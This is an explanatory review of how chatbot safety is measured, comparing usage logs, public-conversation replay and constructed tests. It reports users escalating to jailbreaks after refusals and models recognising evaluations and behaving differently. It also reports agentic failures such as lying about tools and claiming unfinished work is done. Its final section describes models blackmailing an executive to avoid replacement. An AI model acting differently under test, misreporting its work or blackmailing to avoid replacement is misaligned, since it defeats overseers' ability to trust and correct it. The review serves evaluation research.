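A failure rate from a log also depends on the period the log covers. Williams and colleagues found that a typical failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from that model to the next.

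Changing the model can still matter. Among the quarter of categories that varied most, the order reversed and changes between models were larger than those within a deployment, and the largest changes are usually the ones people most want to know about.

Besides the changes to ChatGPT's system prompt, chance probably contributed to the weekly variation. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. GPT-5.2 failed on self-harm in about 5 replies per 100,000, so an average week would include one or two cases, and a single extra case could double that week's rate. The researchers left GPT-5.4 out of the comparison because the data covered too little of the model's time in use.

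Even so, the finding should make readers cautious about figures from a single month, such as Meta's 0.02%. A company that compares the month before a release with the month after may mistake a change in traffic for an improvement in the model. Replaying the same conversations with the old and new models avoids this error.

Part of the change in traffic comes from new users. Over six months, the share of Copilot conversations that were simple lookups fell from 62% to 49%, while the share in which people asked it to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users and found that most barely changed their habits, but newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A developer therefore can't learn how next year's users will behave just by watching this year's users more closely.

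New abilities also bring new requests. People don't ask a chatbot to pay their bills until it can, so logs from before then contain no examples of it paying the wrong bill. Williams and colleagues add that world events, seasons and changes in privacy rules can make old conversations a poor guide to current use.

### How refusals change a log

Users also respond to what a chatbot will and won't do. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this by using the randomness in chatbot replies. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical request in another. If the prompts are alike, the difference in what users do next shows the effect of the refusal.

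Kireyev studied conversations with 15 models from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, focusing on opening messages that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. Some models appeared in more than one pool of conversations, and 13 combinations of model and pool had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

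A simple comparison of refused and answered users would have exaggerated the effect of refusals on whether people continue. For a model called Koala, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue. After Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who send risky requests are more likely to leave after one message, whatever the reply.

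Some users instead persist after a refusal. In one pool of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17% of those messages, compared with 5% of the messages sent after the chatbot had complied. Many users also sent an empty message, which made the model reply again and often produced the content it had just refused. Making a chatbot stricter can therefore decrease or increase the number of risky messages in its log, depending on its users.

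This is a problem for anyone who replays old conversations with a new model. Suppose 1,000 people make a dangerous request, and 600 would send a follow-up if the chatbot answered. If the chatbot refuses and this lowers the follow-up rate by 17 percentage points, roughly Kireyev's estimate for the original GPT-4, the log will contain only 430 follow-ups, all of them replies to a refusal. Users of a new model that is more willing to help will write follow-ups to dangerous answers, but the old log has few examples of these to replay.

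Kireyev measured only whether people continued a conversation, not whether they avoided the subject in later ones. The users were also mostly enthusiasts and testers writing in English. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) offers some evidence of longer-term learning. Within a few encounters, students learned when ChatGPT was likely to decline and roughly what it would say. Some rephrased their requests and others left. One student wrote "dumbass" and ended the conversation after ChatGPT said it could not see the pages of a colouring book. ChatGPT declined that request because of a technical limit, not for safety reasons, but users could learn to expect safety refusals in the same way. A log may therefore contain few dangerous requests because few people want dangerous help or because some have stopped asking.

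### The same advice for different people

Even with a complete log, an overall average can hide harm to a small group, as in the earlier example of people in crisis. Reporting each group separately would solve this if graders could tell from a conversation which group the user belongs to, but often they can't. *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot suggests eating a little less, exercising regularly and not going below 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who sends the same message just after finishing treatment for anorexia.

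To test how much this matters, Kempermann and colleagues wrote questions about health and money based on Reddit posts asking for advice, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each by 14 factors such as income, debts, health and family situation. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with the user's profile. The ratings were based on how likely the advice was to cause harm, how bad the harm could be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

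The table gives the average ratings across the three chatbots.

| What the evaluator knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| User has low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| User has medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| User has high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

An evaluator who knew nothing about the user gave the advice a score of about 5 ("safe"). For highly vulnerable users, the same advice scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Kempermann and colleagues think the uninformed evaluator was implicitly judging the advice for an average user.

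Real people might volunteer the missing facts, so the researchers also added one, three or five of them to each question. They chose the facts using two rankings. Professionals ranked which ones mattered most for safe advice, and about 100 regular chatbot users per topic ranked which ones they would be most likely to mention. In one example from *Safe for Whom?*, a person asking whether to pay off debt or invest first adds that they earn $185,000 a year, then describes their mortgage, car loan and savings.

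The extra facts improved the chatbots' answers a little. With five facts, the average rating for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but it remained about a point below the rating from an evaluator who didn't know the user's circumstances. The choice of ranking made no significant difference because the two lists largely overlapped. For health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. People apparently know what is relevant, at least when asked.

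A realistic message can therefore lack the information that determines whether a reply is harmful. Like the uninformed evaluator, a grader who reads a random sample of single messages from a log will pass some replies that were dangerous for the people who received them. Constructed tests have this problem too, but a tester who invents a user knows who that user is meant to be. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) had already used this approach in a benchmark that tests 18 models on risks specific to particular users.

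The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. They point out that the pattern held for all three chatbots in both subjects, but o3 rated every answer, so a bias in its ratings would have appeared throughout. Some of the drop may be unavoidable. Mistakes about money do more damage to someone with no savings, so even an excellent answer might score lower for them. Without ratings of the best possible answers, nobody can tell how much of the drop a better chatbot could prevent.

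The study used single questions, but in practice chatbots can also draw on information about users from long conversations or from memory of earlier ones. Unlike an outsider, a developer that kept the whole history could give its graders much of the missing context.

### Only the developer can check

A separate objection to relying on logs is that critics don't have the same access to them as developers. A developer can compare critics' prompts with its real traffic and announce that the prompts are unrepresentative, but the critics can't examine the traffic to check. They also can't check how the company defined a failure, chose the time period or filtered the conversations.

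In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the usage figures companies publish: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Georgetown Law (2025) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of mental-health crises. OpenAI did not describe in detail how it identified these users' conversations or commit to regular updates.

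Without logs, outsiders also find it harder to improve their tests. They could, for instance, have a model simulate users, but Center for Humane Technology points out that checking whether simulated users behave like real ones requires a large set of real conversations. Developers can therefore criticise a test as unrealistic while holding the data testers need to make it more realistic.

Researchers have asked for access to usage logs for years. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) called on companies to share chat logs and other usage data through systems that protect users' privacy. UC Riverside (2025) published a critique objecting that OpenAI was offering grants of $5,000 to $100,000 for research on AI and mental health while withholding the usage records that would help most.

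Companies have reason to be cautious about sharing logs, because people tell chatbots things they would not want strangers to read. In spring 2026, Anthropic tried a compromise. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR designed their own studies, and Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations using its privacy-preserving analysis tool. Anthropic removed or redacted 2% to 3% of the groups of conversations it reviewed, representing 3% to 4% of the conversations, and published the exact outputs it gave the researchers. Anthropic's team still had the final say on what to share, and it also reviewed whether the write-ups described the method and data accurately.

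Researchers can instead collect conversations without the companies. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets, all collected with users' consent and covering about 5,000 people and 52 models. The collection is useful for studying what people ask about but small for measuring rare failures. It has 85,633 replies, so a failure that occurs in 5 replies per 100,000 would appear about four times across all 52 models.

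### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can get around the shortage of recent logs by running OpenAI's deployment simulation on WildChat instead of private conversations. There was good reason to doubt that this would work, because WildChat's conversations were two to three years old and people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects.

OpenAI could test the idea because it knew the real failure rates. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply. They graded the new replies and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT traffic after each model's release. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations.

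Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to 19 categories of failure and five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. Most estimates were close enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but some were far off. For 95% of the estimates, the error was at most about 11-fold in either direction.

The replay also detected GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which is using web search as a calculator, at a rate similar to that in real use. This is encouraging because the models that wrote WildChat's original replies did not have the problem, so an outsider could have found a failure specific to a new model by replaying old conversations.

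WildChat was less reliable for comparing models. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two GPT-5 models would fail less often in a given category, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A regulator could use the method to learn roughly how common a kind of failure is, but a small predicted difference between two models would be weak evidence that one fails less often.

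The estimates were worst for failures related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools, claiming to have finished work that isn't done and promising to work in the background. WildChat contains few such conversations, and about 3% of the sample consisted of a single greeting.

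They report that errors in the six agentic categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across eight misalignment categories, which include those six. A second measure, which allows for chance variation in rare events, also found significantly larger errors in the agentic categories. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in Codex. WildChat might be an even poorer guide to what a coding agent does.

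Developers also rarely let outsiders see a model's reasoning, which can reveal whether the model knew that its answer was uncertain or false. Williams and colleagues therefore graded the replies again with the reasoning hidden. Across the misalignment categories, the average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few categories the test could easily have missed a real effect. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, the error rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. It grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

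OpenAI still had some advantages over outsiders when the reasoning was hidden. Sheahan and Carroll ran the replays through the same safety systems as the deployed product. An outsider would normally use the API, without ChatGPT's system prompt and filters. Differences of this kind caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's private simulations, so an outsider's errors could be larger than OpenAI's.

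OpenAI also validated the method only on its own models. WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so it may suit ChatGPT better than Claude or Gemini. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies, but they had no real failure rates from the three companies besides OpenAI to check the results against. Williams and colleagues have urged those three to run the check on their own traffic. Until one does, outsiders can use WildChat to estimate how often Claude or Gemini fails, but their estimates will have no measured margin of error.

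## Whether constructed tests predict behaviour in ordinary use

Most safety tests still use constructed prompts, so it matters whether a model that does badly on them also does badly with real users. Researchers can check this by giving the same models a constructed test and something closer to ordinary use, and comparing the results. Few have had real traffic, so most have relied on stand-ins such as more realistic prompts, public conversations or answers that people got from their own accounts.

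### Gender bias in short and long answers

A common test for gender bias gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "nurse is", and measures how likely the next word is to be "she" or "he", though hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared this test with three tasks that people give chatbots: writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, inventing a typical user of a product for design research, and writing a short passage for someone learning English.

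The researchers used 40 occupations, half with mostly female workers and half with mostly male ones. For the standard test, they calculated the probability of a masculine next word (m) and a feminine one (f), scaled to add up to 1. For the realistic tasks, they had each model write at least 30 texts per occupation and counted how many were about a man or a woman. They then calculated three measures of bias, each an average over the occupations:

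neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

Here s is the probability of the gender that fits the stereotype for the job, and a is the probability of the other. Suppose a model portrays 70% of mechanics as men and 70% of nurses as women. Its skew is zero, because the two jobs cancel out, but its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.4.

The table shows how closely the standard test's ranking of the models matched their ranking on each realistic task. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

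| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Invented product users | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Someone who used the standard test to pick the least biased of three Llama-2 models would have been right in three of nine comparisons, the number expected from guessing.

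These correlations cover only seven of the study's nine models, because the researchers could not get word probabilities for the other two. A rank correlation across seven models has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the standard test could have some predictive value that the study was too small to detect. Lum and colleagues conclude only that nobody yet has evidence to justify relying on such tests.

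The realistic tasks also correlated only weakly with one another, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18. This makes the standard test's failure less surprising, because if three tasks produce unrelated rankings, no single test can have a correlation above about 0.58 with all of them. A company making a language-learning app therefore can't learn much about its product's bias from results on a bedtime-story task. The researchers wrote the realistic prompts themselves and did not check them against what users type.

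Bias tests can also miss unfair decisions. Cyberey, Ji and Evans, in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, studied ten models on two tasks in which a model's predictions determine who gets a resource or an opportunity. Common measures, such as the average gap in performance between groups, did not reliably capture the resulting harm. For example, two groups of job applicants can get the same average score even though all the highest scores, and therefore all the jobs, go to one group.

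### Political slant

Early tests of political slant gave models multiple-choice questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which places people on a political spectrum. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2024 finding by some of the same researchers that the positions a model chose when it had to pick from a list often differed from those it expressed when it could answer freely.

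They therefore built a new test from real requests. They searched 1.77 million opening messages from five collections, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and identified 212 political issues and about 8,700 requests for help writing about politics. They turned those requests into 3,916 templates, keeping the users' spelling mistakes. For example, one user's request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about any issue. Combining every template with every issue, in neutral, positive and negative versions, produced 2.49 million prompts.

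Röttger and colleagues tested eight models on 1,000 of the templates. When the prompt was neutral, each model took one position in at least half of its replies on more than 70% of the issues. Sometimes that position was neutral, but GPT-4o-mini leaned consistently for or against on 111 of the 212 issues. For instance, it usually wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, although Americans disagree about it. The researchers had data on US voters' opinions for 20 issues, and on 17 of them the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

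IssueBench's prompts are worded realistically, but their distribution doesn't match real use. Each template counts once, however many people used it, and some combinations of template and issue are requests that probably nobody has made, such as "a very bad and chaotic rap" about the Holocaust. The researchers also removed any sign of which side the user wanted the text to take. IssueBench is therefore good evidence of a model's default position on an issue, but it doesn't measure how often users receive slanted text they didn't ask for.

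OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports results from both a constructed test and real traffic. The test has about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On one topic, the neutral version asks "Are young moms happy?", while the charged conservative version asks why so many young women are "brainwashed to believe that children are a curse". GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias.

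The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, which it says resemble typical use, and moderate bias on the charged prompts, which make up two-fifths of the test. When it applied the same grading method to a sample of real traffic, it estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias.

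The two results are compatible, but the test score measures average severity on political questions, while the traffic figure is a share of replies on all subjects. OpenAI attributes the low share partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, but it does not say how rarely, so the failure rate on those questions is unknown, as with Meta's figure for sexual content. OpenAI also published one traffic figure instead of one for each model, so readers can't tell whether users saw anything like the 30% improvement.

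### Asking models about themselves

People's answers to personality questionnaires give some indication of how they will behave, and researchers have tried the same questionnaires on language models. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires about self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then gave the models tasks adapted from psychology experiments, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model would change its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

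About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, which is more than chance alone should produce. But only 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, and guessing would get 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score on the questionnaire but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in to the user.

Larger models did somewhat better. The links matched human patterns 82% of the time for the largest Qwen model, the only one whose result was clearly better than chance. A model's answers may also predict its behaviour in a way that differs from the human pattern, which a comparison with people would miss.

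In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) addressed this problem by writing 300 questionnaire items about chatbot habits, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample of the replies for five traits.

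The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings was 0.09. Imperfect ratings can hide a real relationship, but these were reliable enough that a questionnaire that worked well would have shown correlations of at least 0.55. The correlation for caution was especially poor, at −0.14. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's answers described a model slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, which was still too uncertain to rule out zero.

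Contreras also had three AI models rate the replies. The questionnaire's scores for responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who relied on AI graders would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked. Contreras treats the finding as suggestive because it rests on one comparison with a p-value of 0.04. It is still a reason for caution about any study in which AI models grade both the constructed test and the ordinary conversations, because a shared grading error could make the two appear to agree.

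In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used real users' questions to measure behaviour, which neither of the other studies did. They took 104 questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column. Each question had five possible replies, and earlier research with 681 people had linked many of these replies to particular values or personality traits. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight models was to produce each reply, and used these probabilities to rank the values and traits for each model.

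Those rankings had an average correlation of only 0.11 to 0.31 with the rankings from questionnaires, depending on the questionnaire. Two questionnaires about the same traits or values correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.74 to 0.77. For people, questionnaire scores did help predict which of the replies they would identify with.

Song and colleagues think part of the explanation is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, so models can give the socially desirable answer. When they reworded the items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. The study's measure of behaviour is indirect, however, because the models did not write the five replies and might rarely have given any of them.

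Together, these studies are strong evidence against using questionnaires to predict what a model will do. They are weaker evidence against safety tests in general, because most safety tests give the model a request and grade its response.

### The same question in a test and in a user's account

A test may get a different answer from the one users see, even when the prompt is identical. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) showed this by comparing answers from users' own accounts with answers from the same models through the API, where the models had no information about a user. The researchers paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their accounts and copy back the answers.

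When the question asked for recommended companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from the API and 35% of answers from users' accounts. Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%, respectively. Answers from users' accounts were more varied on all nine questions that asked for recommendations. On one multiple-choice medical question, users' accounts produced all four possible answers, three of them wrong, while the API did not produce all four.

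Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to personalisation, since ChatGPT can draw on memories of earlier conversations and Gemini on a person's search history. But the apps may also have had different system prompts and settings from the API, and the experiment did not separate these causes. The researchers deliberately chose exam questions on which the models' answers already varied. None of the 13 questions asked for dangerous help, so the study doesn't show whether tests through an API make chatbots look safer or less safe than they are.

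The researchers also tried to reproduce the effect with simulated users, adding either old WildChat conversations or an invented user profile to each API request. The profiles tended to produce even more varied recommendations than real accounts did, so simulated users can overstate the variety. On 514 exam questions, a model's score varied between simulated users by an amount comparable to the 3.7 percentage points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. A test without any user information could therefore rank closely matched models in the wrong order.

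### Near-perfect agreement between WildChat and Petri

The best evidence for constructed tests comes from a comparison with Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations designed to draw out high-stakes failures. The comparison uses replies that Sheahan and Carroll collected by replaying WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of what to look for. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores.

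The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They agreed this closely even though Petri's conversations are artificial and often long, while many in WildChat are brief and ordinary.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri, and are unsure which is right. WildChat may measure a broad tendency to behave well that also affects how a model acts when the stakes are high, in which case ordinary conversations would give some evidence about rare, serious dangers. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, and not on the deception and sabotage it is designed to find. Both tests would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about serious dangers. Researchers could check by ranking the models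 again using only Petri's most serious failures.

The models' ages may also explain some of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time in both sets of scores. If newer models tend to do better on almost any test, two tests can agree closely across a mix of old and new models even if they measure different things. Comparing models released in the same month would be a stricter test.

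An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies, including those from other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it might favour its own family, which has similar rules and safety training. They repeated the grading with OpenAI's o3 and got almost the same order, with only 5 of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 could share the bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check. The agreement with Petri is some reassurance because a rival company developed that test, but it can't rule out a small bias.

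Agreement was weaker for particular kinds of failure. The researchers ranked five OpenAI models on each of 18 kinds, and the rankings from WildChat and from real traffic had an average correlation of 0.57. WildChat's estimates of how often failures occur were even less accurate, especially for agentic work. A test can therefore rank models well overall but be a poor guide to which one is most likely to fail in a specific way, for example by inventing facts.

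### Agreement that depends on the kind of harm

Constructed tests' rankings of models also differ more for some harms than for others. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, the study that crossed five benchmarks' prompts with their scoring methods, examined how consistently the benchmarks ranked 13 open-source models on each kind of harm. It compared this with how consistently a single benchmark ranked the models on different kinds of harm. The table gives the average rank correlations for six of the ten kinds.

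| Kind of harm | Different benchmarks, same harm | Same benchmark, different harms |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The benchmarks rank models similarly on fraud and adult content, but a model's ranking on fraud is almost as closely related to its ranking on other harms. The benchmarks may mostly measure a general willingness to comply with harmful requests. People had also modified three of the 13 models to stop them refusing. Two of these ranked near the bottom in every combination of prompts and scoring, which makes the rankings more likely to agree.

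For privacy, hate and political campaigning, the choice of benchmark affects the ranking more than the kind of harm does, partly because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a failure. If someone asks how surveillance cameras could reveal private information, one scoring method counts any substantial explanation as unsafe, while another counts only specific, usable instructions.

Constructed tests can agree with each other and still fail to predict behaviour in ordinary use. But if two benchmarks rank models differently on privacy, at least one of the rankings must be wrong for ordinary use.

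### Ranking models, detecting changes and estimating rates

Constructed tests have worked best for ranking models by overall safety when the models differ widely. The agreement between Petri and WildChat supports this use, though nobody has confirmed such a ranking against real traffic from several companies. The tests are much less reliable for choosing between similar models. In the crossed comparison, one model adapted for financial work moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the prompts and scoring method. Rankings for a particular failure also need separate evidence, as the results on gender bias and privacy show.

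Constructed tests have a mixed record at detecting changes in behaviour. OpenAI's tests correctly showed the improvement it had trained for in sensitive conversations, but across a wider range of failures, its challenging prompts did little better than chance at predicting the direction of large changes. A developer can reasonably use a constructed test to check whether a planned fix worked, but shouldn't take an unchanged score as evidence that nothing else got worse.

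Constructed tests have done worst at estimating how often failures occur in real use, and an unrealistic mix of prompts is only part of the problem. In the crossed comparison, changing the scoring method tended to alter the measured failure rate more than changing the prompts did. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scoring method rated 97% of the models' replies to its prompts unsafe, while JailbreakBench's method rated about 12% of the same replies unsafe. Correcting the mix of prompts would not have settled which figure to use.

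## Whether artificial scenarios change how a model behaves

Reweighting a test's results to match the mix of prompts users really send only works if the model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user. If the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the measured failure rates are wrong, and reweighting cannot correct them.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 20% of a certain kind of request when nothing suggests a test, but on only 2% when it recognises one. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, the tester will measure a failure rate of

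0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

Even a tester who knows exactly how common such requests are will underestimate the failures by a factor of about 3.6.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know researchers are watching.

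### Telling a test from a real conversation

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models transcripts from a set of 1,000 and asked whether each came from a test. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

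Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. Li and colleagues also found two weaknesses in the earlier method. A set of questions that works well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08. The ratings also depend on which model wrote the replies in the "real" transcripts. Every model in one comparison rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so models that appear to recognise a test may partly be responding to writing style.

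Williams and colleagues reduced this second problem by having GPT-5.2 write the replies in all the transcripts they compared. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as a test or real use. It flagged 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of transcripts from deployment simulation. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it flagged were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

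These figures do not show that a model recognises a test while taking it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues made this objection to Needham's study in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), pointing out that a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones can't tell whether its own computer is indoors. Likewise, the GPT-5.2 detector shows that traditional tests contain plenty of clues, but not that the copy of GPT-5.2 taking the test used any of them.

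### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Williams and colleagues had AI monitors read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before each answer. One monitor looked for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model's behaviour.

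| Transcripts | Detector flags a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning includes metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

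Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The zeros for coding and mathematics are unsurprising, since those are not alignment tests. But even in the tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test far less often than the detector detected one. Nearly all of the 26.8% comes from one large test involving sabotage, where the rate was 44%. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the monitor found no such statements.

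The monitors also rated, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions. The ratings averaged 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward hacking tests, compared with less than 0.1 in both real and simulated conversations. These ratings are the study's closest measure of whether the model acted on its awareness. But they are an AI's interpretation of the model's reasoning and actions, and the researchers did not remove the awareness to see whether the behaviour changed.

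A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models. In each one, it found a pattern that distinguished test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal pattern on a given prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random pattern predicted this just as well.

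To test cause and effect more directly, Feng and colleagues found the 5,000 neurons (individual units inside the network) whose activity changed most when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, then held each at its usual level for other text. The share of replies that mentioned testing, which had ranged from 13% to 52% depending on the model and benchmark, fell to 1.4% or less. The model QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests.

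Refusals also fell in replies that would never have mentioned a test, so the drop doesn't show that the model had been refusing because it thought it was in one. The researchers estimate that mentioning a test explains only 4% to 10% of the drop. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, because some of them support both awareness and refusal. Testers therefore can't remove the effect of awareness just by discarding the replies that mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds only a weak connection in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently in it.

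### The dispute over the blackmail experiment

The best-known argument about artificial scenarios concerns Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

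In a separate version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. Recognising the test may have made the model look much safer, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else in the model's reasoning could have affected both its stated belief and its decision.

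Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think we can learn little from the experiment about how models behave outside it. They compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement about their work faded after one of them, Herb Terrace, systematically studied recordings and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

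In their view, Anthropic's scenario prompted blackmail in a similar way. It closed off other ways for the model to achieve its goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Anthropic's supplementary material acknowledges. The result could not show whether the model would do the same in a less contrived situation, or how often such situations arise.

Summerfield and colleagues also question what such experiments show about a model even within the scenario. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals and treat its pursuit of the wrong one as sinister. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. If a model told to recommend one dessert also learns that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would call that scheming. Without such comparisons, a researcher can't tell whether a model has a harmful tendency or is just following confusing instructions.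 They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he will behave offstage.

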